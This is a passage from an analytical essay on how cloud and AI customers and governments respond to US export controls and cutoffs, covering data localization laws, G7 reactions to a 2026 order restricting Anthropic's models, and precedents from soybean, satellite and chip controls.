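Customers could also protect themselves without leaving their provider. If a firm encrypts its files and keeps the keys, the provider stores only scrambled data and can't give a government readable files, even when ordered to. More than 90% of the companies that Forrester surveyed said the leak had led them to use more encryption. The method works best for stored data, because a cloud computer normally has to decrypt data to process it. In NTT's paper, Ilja Summala, technology chief of the consultancy Nordcloud, said that encryption had become a top corporate priority even though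 "buying decisions have not necessarily changed as yet".

American providers meanwhile built data centres where their customers were. IBM spent more than $1 billion on overseas sites to reassure foreign buyers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now run over 140 very large data centres in Europe, according to Mobile Europe's *European cloud providers tread water in growing market*. They invested more than €14 billion there in the year to mid-2021, according to John Dinsdale, a chief analyst at Synergy, in Digitalisation World's *European cloud providers double in size but lose market share*. The new sites made service faster as well as reassuring customers, and European rivals could not match the spending. Dinsdale found it "almost impossible to imagine" the market changing much within five years, and European providers' share has barely moved since.

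Storing data in a local data centre does not put it beyond the reach of American law if an American company runs the centre. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) examined 775 data centres outside the United States and found that foreign companies operated about 53% of them by investment value. Only 11% had a confirmed domestic operator, and the operators of the rest could not be identified. Many customers seem to have accepted a local data centre as good enough.

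The few customers who left may not have gained much privacy. Castro noted that German law let intelligence officials monitor telecommunications without a court order, and he quoted the research firm IDC's view that data was generally better protected in the United States than in most of Europe. He was defending American providers, but a Munich firm that moved to a German host may well have left itself open to German surveillance instead of American. As in safety arbitrage, a customer who leaves a provider out of distrust may not check whether the next one is better.

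### The prosecutor's email account

Snowden's documents made customers fear that someone was reading their data, while the June 2026 order made them fear losing a service, which encryption can't prevent. Cloud customers had also feared losing a service in 2025.

On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, Associated Press, May 2025) cited court staff as saying that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft did not comment at first. In June its president, Brad Smith, said its actions "did not in any way involve the cessation of services to the ICC", according to JusticeInfo.

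Both statements can be true, because Smith was talking about the court and the staff were talking about Khan's email account. Techzine reports that Smith said Microsoft stayed in contact with the court over "disconnecting" that account. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* attributes another version to Microsoft, in which the court itself moved the account to Proton. The public record does not settle who made the decision, but a European institution's prosecutor lost his American email account after an American president put him under sanctions.

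Two weeks before the AP story, Microsoft had tried to calm this fear. It promised to contest any government order to halt its cloud operations in Europe, and to make arrangements to keep customers running if it seemed likely to lose (Chan, 2025, *Microsoft says it will ‘vigorously’ contest any government orders*). The promise concerned orders to halt operations, not sanctions on a named person. In June, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. He added that this had never happened.

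A company that promises to go to court still cannot guarantee that its government will not act. Governments' own guarantees seem to affect trade. The European Commission can declare that another country protects personal data adequately, which lets European firms send data there without extra legal safeguards. Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions*, found that digital trade was 6% to 14% higher for countries with such a decision, after allowing for trade agreements and other differences. The difference probably reflects less paperwork as well as greater trust.

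In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company. The court is only one customer, and its staff were personally under sanctions. Synergy's latest market figures were published in July 2025, too early to show whether other customers followed.

### Whether AI customers would behave the same way

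Changing an AI model can be much easier than moving a cloud system. A developer on OpenRouter can often do it by editing one line of code, with no databases to move. There are also comparable products now, at least for ordinary work, and the Chinese ones are cheaper, whereas in 2013 the American clouds had the advantage of scale. So two of the obstacles that kept cloud customers from leaving are weak for AI, and a manager who plans to leave an American model provider is more likely to do it than one who planned to leave Amazon. Firms that have spent months testing a model for medical or banking work are more like the cloud customers.

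People do not always switch providers, even when switching is easy. Shoppers can easily go to another store, yet *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) found no fall in revenue at 302 stores of an American retailer after it disclosed a large data breach. The study tracked sales for 20 weeks around the disclosure, and the result held for stores with both large and small revenues. Internet users in the United States also had easy ways to protect themselves after Snowden, but *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* found that their interest in privacy rose while their behaviour hardly changed. Both cases involved a loss of privacy that most people never felt. Fable 5's users did notice when it stopped working, so the comparison probably understates how they would react to a second shutdown.

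The compromises that kept cloud customers with American firms mostly do not work for hosted AI models. A model ordinarily has to read a customer's request to answer it, so the customer cannot keep the encryption key to itself. Local data centres would not have helped in June either, because the order applied by nationality. A German customer would have lost access to Fable 5 even if Anthropic had been running it in Frankfurt.

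## How governments respond with data localization and national AI

The German government has more defences against a rule like the June order than a customer in Munich does. It can tell its staff which software to use, forbid companies to send certain data abroad, and pay for a domestic alternative. The French government has started requiring civil servants to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French video-conferencing system, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Portugal's data protection authority ordered a government agency to stop using the American security company Cloudflare, according to *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization* (Swire and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025).

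The Toronto firm in the earlier example would keep its American model as long as the model was worth enough more than the alternative. A civil servant in Paris can't make that choice, so governments can move a lot of use at once. In the worked example of an order's total effect, the order did net harm once more than 1% of bystanders' use moved to a riskier foreign provider. If governments accounted for 4% of that use and moved half of their share to such a provider, 2% of bystanders' use would move even if no private customer switched.

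### What localization laws require

Data localization laws require data to be stored or processed locally. They affect AI because people who use a hosted model send their text to the provider's servers. If a hospital may not send patient records abroad, its doctors cannot paste them into a model that runs in Virginia. The provider would have to run the model locally, or the hospital would have to use a different model, even if the law doesn't mention American AI.

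Data localization laws differ in how hard they make it to move data out of a country. *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023), a study for the OECD, describes the range of restrictions.

The mildest data localization laws require only a local copy. British companies may store their accounting records abroad as long as they keep a copy in the UK. Russia's 2015 law is much broader. It requires companies to keep Russian citizens' personal data in databases inside Russia, although as first written it let them send copies abroad. Russia blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for not complying.

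Stricter laws require companies to keep the data in the country and nowhere else. In 2018 India's central bank told payment companies to store their data on Indian transactions only in India. It later explained that they could process a payment abroad if they then deleted the foreign copy. Indonesia's 2019 regulation on electronic systems also covers processing, and makes an exception only if a government authority decides that the storage technology is not available in the country.

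Other laws let data leave the country under certain conditions. In China, a company that handles personal data on a million or more people must pass a security assessment before it sends personal data abroad. After assessing the risks itself, the company applies to its provincial regulator and then to the national one. The national regulator has 45 days to decide and may consider anything it thinks necessary. Approval lasts two years. Del Giovane and colleagues count China's rules among the strictest, partly because terms such as "important data" are vague.

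The European Union does not generally require companies to store personal data in Europe, but they may send it abroad only if it stays protected there. In 2015 and 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down arrangements that allowed easy transfers to the United States. Both cases began with a complaint by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, who objected to Facebook sending his data to a country where, as Snowden had shown, the NSA could access it.

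European regulators then issued guidance that, according to law professor Théodore Christakis, seemed to prohibit almost all transfers of personal data that the recipient could read. That would rule out most use of US-hosted AI models for requests containing personal data, since a model normally needs a request in readable form to answer it. A new agreement in July 2023 allowed transfers to the United States again, but its opponents soon challenged it in court too.

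The 2020 judgment took effect with no transition period. Firms in Europe that relied on the old arrangement got no more notice than Anthropic's customers did in June 2026, although the European firms did get published reasons. American providers could fairly say that European rules are hard to plan around too.

### How many there are

Cory and Dascoli (2021), in *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally*, counted 67 localization measures in 35 countries in 2017 and 144 in 62 countries in 2021. They did the count for ITIF, the think tank behind the 2013 forecast of cloud losses, which wants governments to stop passing such laws. An OECD study by Del Giovane and colleagues found 96 measures in 40 countries by early 2023, but it counted only explicit requirements. Cory and Dascoli also included rules that make transfers so costly or uncertain that firms give up and store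 data locally, so the lower figure doesn't mean that governments had repealed a third of the measures.

Both counts of data localization measures show growth. About half of the measures in the OECD study date from after 2015, and more than two-thirds of all the measures ban data from leaving the country. These bans make up 91% of the measures outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 35% of those inside it.

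About a third of the data localization measures apply across the whole economy. Most of the others cover particular sectors, most often finance (16% of all measures), the public sector (14%) and telecommunications (11%). Banks and ministries find it expensive to change AI models, so if a localization law makes them switch, they will probably be slow to switch back.

Some governments have moved away from data localization. Denmark used to require companies to keep their accounting records in the country, but since 2015 it has let them store the records anywhere as long as the authorities can access them. By 2022, 32 countries had signed trade agreements that ban localization, with exceptions.

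### Why governments do it

The June order could lead to many more of these laws if governments pass them because they cannot predict what foreign governments will do, but it matters much less if they pass them to protect local firms or control their own citizens.

Europe's rules are partly a response to American surveillance, since Schrems's complaint followed Snowden's disclosures. But localization is much older than Snowden, and the earliest measure in the OECD study dates from 1967. The growth after 2015 could be a reaction to American surveillance or, more simply, a result of companies collecting far more data.

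The reasons governments give for data localization include privacy, national security, data security, regulators' need for access, and sometimes the growth of domestic industry, but researchers disagree about how far to trust them. Del Giovane and colleagues warn that a government may cite cybersecurity while pursuing protectionism. Cory and Dascoli think that nearly all localization proposals have mixed motives, and that the main one is often hidden. By contrast, the World Bank's *Crossing borders* (2021) finds that limits on data transfers usually come from non-economic concerns such as privacy and national security.

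A better test is whether a law would achieve its stated purpose. Tax inspectors need access to a company's books, and Denmark secured that access without any rule on where they were kept. India's central bank said it needed full access to payment data to supervise the industry, which a local copy would have provided. The ban on keeping copies abroad must therefore have had some other purpose. It raised costs for Visa and Mastercard, which compete in India with RuPay, a domestic card network.

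Storing data locally does not protect it from the US government if an American company runs the data centre, because the company must still obey American orders. A government that wanted this protection would have to require local companies as well as local servers. *The National Security Internet* (Chander, 2026) calls this demand "data localization squared" and argues that enforcing it requires a new kind of legal immunity from foreign jurisdiction. Laws that regulate only where data is stored are better suited to domestic purposes, because they put the data within reach of the local police.

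Chander and Lê argue in *Data Nationalism* (2015) that governments used legitimate worries about surveillance to justify data localization measures that improved neither privacy nor security. They summarize the risk as "censorship + data localization = total control". CSIS's *The Real National Security Concerns over Data Localization* similarly argues that authoritarian governments cite counterterrorism or foreign influence to justify localization, and gain more power to watch and censor their own people.

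Foreign unpredictability therefore seems to be one cause of localization in Europe and a minor one in most other places. Many of these laws would exist even if Washington had never alarmed other governments. The June order's most likely effect on them is to give a better argument to officials who already wanted localization for other reasons.

### What localization does to cyber defence

Swire and Kennedy-Mayo studied how barriers to moving data across borders affect the people who defend computer systems. They reviewed the literature, which had no systematic treatment of the question, and read about 200 comments that companies, trade bodies and others had sent to European regulators on the guidance that followed the 2020 judgment. About a quarter of the comments expressed concern that the guidance would amount to localization.

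Swire and Kennedy-Mayo's main method was to work through ISO 27002, an international standard for managing information security. It sets out 14 groups of controls, such as access control, backup and incident handling. For each group, they considered whether a company could still follow the standard if personal data could not leave a country. They concluded that localization would damage 13 of the 14, all except physical security, which is local anyway.

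The effect is so broad because European law counts IP addresses, device identifiers and usernames as personal data, and security teams rely mostly on these. Suppose an employee logs in at a company's Lyon office, and an hour later an attacker uses the employee's stolen password to log in at its Chicago office. A security team that sees both logins will notice that nobody can travel that fast. If the French records cannot leave France, the team in Chicago sees only the second login, which looks ordinary.

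The company could move its security team to Lyon and send the American records there. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo call this the "black hole effect" because data flows into the localizing country and cannot come out. The move works, at some expense, if only one country localizes. If India does too, nobody can lawfully look at all the company's records together anywhere.

Localization also cuts companies off from outside help. Many security firms have their best experts in one or two countries, and those experts could no longer examine a breach remotely. Small businesses would suffer most because they can't afford experts of their own. A companion paper, *Risks to cybersecurity from data localization, organized by techniques, tactics and procedures* (Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues, 2024), examines specific methods of attack and defence. Among other problems, localization makes it harder for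 defenders to identify attackers and limits test attacks that use data from several continents.

The figure of 13 out of 14 counts the kinds of practice that localization hampers, not how badly it hampers them. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo did not test whether companies in localizing countries suffer more breaches. They also assumed a complete ban on transfers. Most of the damage would disappear if a country let security records leave, and they suggest such exceptions. Swire advises a law firm and directs research at the Cross-Border Data Forum, so he has some sympathy for open transfers. The Lyon example is still hard to dispute.

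Supporters of local control have several replies. Christakis considers European worries about foreign snooping genuine and legitimate, and would allow restrictions proportionate to the risk. A market as large as China can support its own first-rate data centres and security firms, though a small country may not be able to support even one such centre or firm. New forms of encryption may eventually let security teams compare records without reading them, but few organisations use these methods yet.

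The June order is another argument for local control. Security specialists usually aim to keep data confidential, accurate and available. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo treat attacks that knock a service offline as a threat to availability, and a letter from the Commerce Department can also cut off a foreign customer's service. Such a letter can't cut off a system under local control. But if the law also bans copies abroad, the country has no backup beyond the reach of an earthquake or an invading army. A government can avoid this tradeoff by keeping a domestic supplier ready while still allowing data to leave the country.

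### What governments did after 12 June

G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains in France three days after the order, and their first response was to ask for access back. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that delegates spoke to Lutnick around the opening dinner about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies. European officials worried that Mythos could help criminals attack banks, while no European bank had been able to use it to find its own weaknesses. The EU wanted access to study the model.

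The summit's joint statement promised closer cooperation on AI, but the G7 has no formal powers and the lunch produced no binding commitments. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to use the best models safely, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led coalition to set international rules. Both men run companies that would lose customers if countries pursued AI independently.

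The trusted-partner idea seems to have gone no further. According to Anthropic, the organisations that Lutnick approved on 26 June were American. Once he lifted the controls, no one needed an exemption. The scheme could return with the next order, and it would make American policy more predictable if Washington published the conditions for joining and the procedure for removing a member. If one official could change the list at any time, countries such as Canada and Germany would be about as exposed as before.

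By early December, there was no public sign of a new law or new funding that clearly resulted from the order in any of the countries that reacted most visibly. Six months is a short time for a parliament or finance ministry to act, so this is weak evidence about the long run. It does show that most of what leaders pointed to in June was already under way.

In June, the European Commission unveiled a package of measures to boost home-grown AI and other technology. Such a package takes months to draft, so it cannot have been a response to a letter sent on 12 June. The Commission can only propose laws, and the European Parliament and member governments usually take more than a year to agree on them. Officials mention Mistral more than any other company, but Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* that critics outside France think one national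 champion is a weak basis for a European strategy.

**The United Kingdom.** On 2 July Computer Weekly's *Data dive* (2026) described a "wave of sovereign-tech measures" from Britain and the EU, and compared it with a $2 trillion gap in revenue. Even generous subsidies would be small beside that gap, so Britain will probably keep buying most of its AI from abroad.

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". Before the order, his government had already announced a plan to help middle-sized powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies. The Canadian developer Cohere had bought the German start-up Aleph Alpha earlier in the year, and its chief executive went to Évian to seek similar partnerships with every G7 country. Yet Canada also welcomed the proposal for an American-led coalition. It seems to want a backup supplier while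 keeping its American one.

South Korea's government was already running a competition to develop Korean-language models. After the order, Sung Kim, founder of the Korean start-up Upstage, called AI a "strategic national asset" and urged the country to become as self-reliant as possible, a policy that would benefit his company.

**Japan.** Gordon reports that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. One suggestion was that Japan might turn to OpenAI instead, which would have replaced one American supplier with another. OpenAI was a sensible backup if Japan was worried about Anthropic's quarrel with Washington, but it offered no protection from the US government itself, as the limited release of GPT-5.6 soon showed.

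These reactions are milder than in the simplest version of Clayton and colleagues' model, where governments abandon the dominant supplier altogether. None of these governments told its banks or hospitals to stop using American models. Perhaps they thought the order was a one-off, or they had nothing good enough to replace Claude with. If the second explanation is right and better domestic models appear, governments would react more strongly to the next order than they did to this one.

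### Where the users would end up

The table sorts the destinations that governments and analysts raised in June.

| Destination | Who raised it | Could Washington cut it off? | Could it be safety arbitrage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another American provider | Japan (OpenAI) | Yes, with a similar letter | Only if that provider is less careful than Anthropic |
| A European or Canadian provider | European officials (Mistral), Canada (Cohere) | Not as easily, unless it relies on American cloud services | Possibly, though the provider answers to a government that can set safety rules |
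| A home-grown model | South Korea, analysts of the Gulf states | Not the model, though it could restrict sales of the chips | Yes, if the developer has little experience of safeguards |
| A Chinese open-weight model | Analysts and private developers | Not after the user has downloaded it | Yes, because the provider cannot monitor or withdraw it |

No G7 government appears to have proposed using a Chinese model in response to the order, and many European politicians do not think one would end their dependence. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green in the European Parliament, wrote in Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026) that Europe was becoming a "digital colony between two AI empires". The large move to Chinese models in 2026 came mostly from private developers and companies, and price explains much of it.

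So when governments force users to switch, the users mostly move to providers those governments can regulate, which makes safety arbitrage less likely than the number of departures from American AI would suggest. Home-grown models are the main exception. Training a strong model from scratch is very expensive, and a country can save most of that cost by adapting an open-weight model, as Thomson Reuters did with Alibaba's Qwen. A government could announce a national model built on Qwen, run it on domestic servers, and still depend on Alibaba's safety training. It could add its own filters and monitoring, but a government that acted because it feared being cut off has no particular reason to consider them.

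## How foreign suppliers grew after limits on soybeans, satellites and chips

A government that wants to depend less on American suppliers needs an alternative supplier, and an export control can bring that supplier its first customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a European firm could develop a rival to an American satellite part for $50 million. Most buyers prefer the American part, so the firm expects to earn only $30 million after running costs and doesn't build the rival. Then the US government restricts exports of the American part. The firm now expects to earn $70 million, so it builds the rival. Because it has already spent the $50 million, it will stay in the market even if the restriction is lifted a few years later, as long as its sales cover its running costs.

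A restriction that everyone expects to end in three months shouldn't have this effect, because most of the extra $40 million would never arrive. It still can if buyers fear another restriction and will pay more for a supplier that Washington can't control. But a government that keeps changing its rules may deter the foreign firm, since the American part could be back on sale by the time the firm is ready. In theory, then, unpredictability could either help or hurt foreign competitors.

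### Soybeans

In the winter of 1972–73, El Niño ruined the anchovy catch off Peru. Anchovies were an important source of protein in animal feed, so buyers switched to soybeans and soybean prices soared. President Nixon, who was trying to hold down inflation, banned exports of American soybeans in June 1973. His administration ended the embargo by 1 October, once it could see that the harvest would be larger than expected, according to *Trade Conflicts and Long-Term Consequences* (Colussi, Coppess and colleagues, 2025).

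American farmers grew about 70% of the world's soybeans at the time. Japan imported 97% of the soybeans it used and relied on the United States for 90%. Washington cancelled Japanese contracts without consulting Japan. Much like Anthropic's foreign customers in 2026, Japanese buyers suddenly lost a supplier, got it back within months and had no assurance that they wouldn't lose it again.

Japan's government responded by making food security a national policy. In 1974 it set up the Japan International Cooperation Agency (JICA), which later invested in soybean farming in the Cerrado, a huge Brazilian savannah that most people thought too poor for large-scale agriculture. The programme ran for about 20 years and cost the Japanese and Brazilian governments 68.4 billion yen, according to JICA's *Transformed Brazil as a Large Agricultural Country*. The European Community, meanwhile, began paying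 its farmers large subsidies to grow oilseeds, which caused trade disputes with the United States into the early 1990s.

Brazilian farmers planted 19 million acres of soybeans in 1977 and 117 million in 2024, while American plantings grew from 58 million to 86 million. More than 60% of Brazil's crop now comes from the Cerrado. Brazil first exported more soybeans than the United States in 2013, and in 2024 it exported about twice as many.

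Nixon's embargo was only one of several causes of the growth in Brazilian soybeans. Much of the early growth was in Brazil's temperate south, where farmers replaced other crops with soybeans. *Japan's 21-year aid program helped put Brazil on the soybean map* lists the embargo as the fifth cause and the work of Embrapa, Brazil's agricultural research agency, as the fourth. Embrapa bred soybeans that could grow near the equator, where days and nights are more equal in length. American science also helped. Andrew Colin McClung, an American soil scientist, shared the 2006 World Food Prize with two Brazilians for working out how to make the Cerrado's acidic soil productive.

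The timing also makes it less likely that the embargo was the main cause of Brazil's growth. Brazil already had a third as much land under soybeans as the United States in 1977, and Colussi and colleagues write that the Japanese programme had a limited impact on production in the 1970s. The Earth Policy Institute traces Brazil's opportunity to the collapse of the anchovy fishery in 1972, which pushed up prices before Nixon acted. Brazil overtook the United States 40 years after the embargo, by which time China had become its biggest agricultural customer. China now buys around 60% of the world's soybean imports.

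None of these accounts estimates how much of Brazil's growth came from the embargo. Brazil would probably have become a large exporter anyway, perhaps some years later.

The effect on Japanese policy is much clearer. The embargo ended before JICA existed, so Japan was protecting itself against another embargo rather than replacing soybeans it couldn't buy, and it kept funding this effort for two decades. The strictness of the rules can't explain this, because the restriction was already gone. So a brief, reversed restriction can have lasting effects, at least on a government. Japan's government did what Clayton and colleagues' model predicts, and a single Japanese feed company could hardly have done the same alone.

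In a later dispute, in 2018, China retaliated against American tariffs by putting a 25% tariff on American soybeans. China had bought about 60% of American soybean exports before the tariff, and by 2024 its share had recovered to only about 50%. Brazilian beans had also become cheaper for Chinese buyers because the dollar was strong, so lost trust doesn't explain the whole drop.

### Satellites

American officials have moved commercial satellites between two sets of export rules three times. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control weapons, are stricter than the Commerce Department's rules, which Lutnick used against Anthropic.

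Responsibility for satellite exports moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 1996. Around that time, engineers from the American manufacturers Loral and Hughes reviewed the crash of a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite. The Defense Department concluded that they had very likely led China to the true cause of the failure. This alarmed Congress because rockets and missiles have a lot in common, and in March 1999 satellites returned to the State Department's list of weapons.

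An American manufacturer then needed a licence or an agreement at every stage of a deal, often before it could hold a technical discussion with the customer. The process was the same for France as for China. The average wait for approval of a technical assistance agreement, which covers such discussions, rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 days in 2006. These figures come from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), based on a Commerce Department survey of 202 space companies.

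The State Department refused only about 1% of the companies' applications, but the companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, mainly because approval took so long. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner 2020) puts the loss at 17% of the industry's foreign sales. Customers often bought from other suppliers because they couldn't tell when approval would come, even though it was almost certain.

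In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began to market an "ITAR-free" satellite, which had no American parts that would bring it under American export rules. Buyers could launch it on cheap Chinese rockets, which the rules barred American satellites from using. American companies complained that the European Space Agency was telling its contractors to find non-American parts and paying to develop rival products.

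Commerce surveyed the industry again for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014). Of the 3,780 organisations that replied, 995 used the export control system for space products, and 35% of those reported losing sales because of it between 2009 and 2012, worth $988 million to $2 billion in total. That is about $250 million to $500 million a year, less than the almost $590 million a year in the first survey, although the second survey covered far more companies.

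The companies' comments help explain why buyers left. One said that it was "the supplier of last choice" for customers in allied countries. A very large company wrote that nearly all other countries had switched to designs without its products, mainly because of "the restrictions and uncertainty that our export controls cause". Some American sellers also couldn't understand the rules. One turned down a Canadian firm's request for satellite magnets to be safe, even though the firm said the magnets weren't controlled.

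These complaints come from companies that wanted looser rules, and nobody can verify the sales they say they lost. Market share should be firmer evidence, but the figure depends on what is counted. The table gives the American share on the three measures in the 2007 assessment.

| What the share measures | Before the 1999 change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–1998) | 52% | 42% |
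| All commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 79% | 65% |
| Those in geosynchronous orbit only | 72% (1994–1998) | 66% | 62% |

The Air Force Research Laboratory considers satellites in geosynchronous orbit, which are large and expensive, the better guide to competitiveness. The American share of these satellites fell by 10 points. The American share fell by about twice as much on the other two measures. In the late 1990s, American companies launched fleets of small satellites for Iridium and Globalstar, which raised the American share in the earlier years.

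Hoffner makes a strong case that the fall was mostly temporary. The dot-com crash bankrupted Iridium and Globalstar, which were American customers of American manufacturers. Manufacturers' revenue also appears in the statistics in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order, so most satellites launched between 1999 and 2001 were ordered before the rules changed. The rules can't have caused much of the fall in those years.

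The American share of satellite manufacturing revenue was back near its old level by 2009, and in 2013 it reached a record 69%, while satellites were still under ITAR. In 2011 William Reinsch, who then led a trade association of exporters, had called the earlier loss "market share that is permanently lost" in Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry*.

The ITAR-free satellite did badly too. Thales Alenia Space, which took over Alcatel's line, had scrapped it by 2013. The best-selling model had never been ITAR-free, because several American suppliers had sold parts for it without a licence. The satellite therefore disappeared before the control ended, unlike in the example at the start of this section, where the European firm keeps its customers afterwards.

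This doesn't prove that the rules were harmless. Without them, the American share might have been higher still, and Hoffner accepts that the cost of licensing held back the commercial market. In the surveys, some parts makers also said they faced new foreign competitors in products such as antennas and atomic clocks. Sales lost to those competitors might not show up in the revenue from finished satellites.

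The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) relaxed the limits by returning most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's rules that November. Congress had insisted on keeping the ban on sales to China, so the buyers who most wanted an ITAR-free satellite still couldn't use an American one there. The 2014 change is therefore a poor test of whether customers return when limits are relaxed.

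The ban on China was strict and fairly clear, and it created the demand for ITAR-free satellites. After 1999 no Chinese operator chose a satellite that was subject to the American rules, according to The Space Review. The lost sales to France, Japan and Canada came from delay and confusion. More licensing staff and a clearer list could have prevented many of those losses without easing the ban on China. Reversals seem to have mattered least, since companies lost sales throughout 1999 to 2014 while the rules stayed the same.

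### Chips

US policy on AI chip exports has reversed repeatedly. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. According to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past*, the stated aim was to keep a small set of technologies from the Chinese military and let other trade continue. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the administration extended the limits to most of the world. Its "diffusion rule" sorted countries into three groups, and only about 18 close allies could buy chips more or less freely. Poland, Switzerland and India were among those facing caps. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule.

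Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had meanwhile designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the limits on sales to China. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Later that year, Trump said China could buy the H200, a much stronger chip. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing applications one by one, and the government charged a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States on the way from Taiwan to China. According to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Kessler, who runs export controls, pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

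By then Beijing was holding the chips back. Washington approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, but Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August, China let in the first deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent. Most of each company's allowance still had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

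AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report from November, says about 600,000 H200 chips were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received around 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, did not say why, or whether sales would resume.

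After Washington reopened the market, Beijing kept Chinese customers from returning. Beijing wants to reduce its dependence on American technology, and the H20 episode gave it a good argument, since no Chinese company could be sure of getting the next shipment. Import limits also reassure investors in Chinese rivals to Nvidia, who would otherwise have to worry that Washington will relent and Nvidia will take the customers back. If that was part of the reason for the limits, American reversals made them more useful to Beijing, but the reversals don't explain why it wanted a domestic chip industry to begin with.

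China was pursuing self-reliance long before the controls. It set up a state fund for the chip industry in 2014 and made chips a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year. Even without the US controls, Beijing might well have restricted Nvidia at some point, though probably not while Chinese companies were so short of chips.

Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Production has presumably grown since then, but as of November 2026 China still could not make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for export.

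Chinese companies have made up some of the shortfall by getting around the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. Chinese companies have also rented time on American chips in other countries, which the Commerce Department moved to stop with a new rule in November 2026. Smuggling and renting weaken the controls, but they don't create a competitor to American chipmakers, because the Chinese developers are still using American chips.

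### What happened to the companies involved

Other studies follow companies before and after a control, which gives better evidence than a timeline. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the Commerce Department adds a Chinese company to one of its lists, so that American firms need a licence to sell it certain goods. Using a database of supplier relationships, it compares American firms that had been selling to a listed company with similar firms in the same industry that sold to other Chinese customers.

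American suppliers pulled back much further than the law required. In the three years after a listing, they ended 50% to 75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues suggest suppliers feared that an unlisted customer might pass goods to a listed one, which could put the supplier in breach of the law, or that the customer would be listed next. These customers are the bystanders in the earlier formula, except that here the American seller left the foreign buyer.

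A government could reduce the fear of future listings by publishing its criteria. The fear of illegal resale comes from how strict the rules are, so better procedure would reduce it less. The study can't show how much each fear contributed.

American suppliers did not find replacement customers at home or in allied countries within three years. Their shares fell by about 2.5% after a listing, which cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion in total. Their revenue and employment also fell. The listed Chinese companies found new suppliers in China, and their existing non-American suppliers earned more. ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines for producing advanced chips, sold more to China until the Dutch government restricted its exports under American pressure.

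Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 rule that restricted exports to China of goods with possible military uses. Officials listed 77 types of product, then removed 18 after public comments and a review. Companies that had been importing those 18 are a natural comparison group for companies that had been importing the other 59.

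Companies that lost access to products restricted by the 2007 export rule raised their spending on research and development by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Their Chinese suppliers of those products more than quadrupled their patent applications in the restricted technologies. Officials had published the rule in draft, opened it to comment and then kept it in place, so even a steady control can push the other side to develop its own technology. The rule wasn't entirely predictable, though, because exporters had trouble telling which Chinese customers had military ties, and many avoided doubtful sales.

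Liu and colleagues also found that suppliers from other countries did not make up for the lost American goods. Imports of the restricted products from all countries combined fell by 55%. Crosignani and colleagues found that non-American suppliers gained. Both findings could be true, because the studies covered different rules in different years, and a Dutch supplier could well earn more from China without replacing everything the Americans used to sell there.

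### The case for the controls

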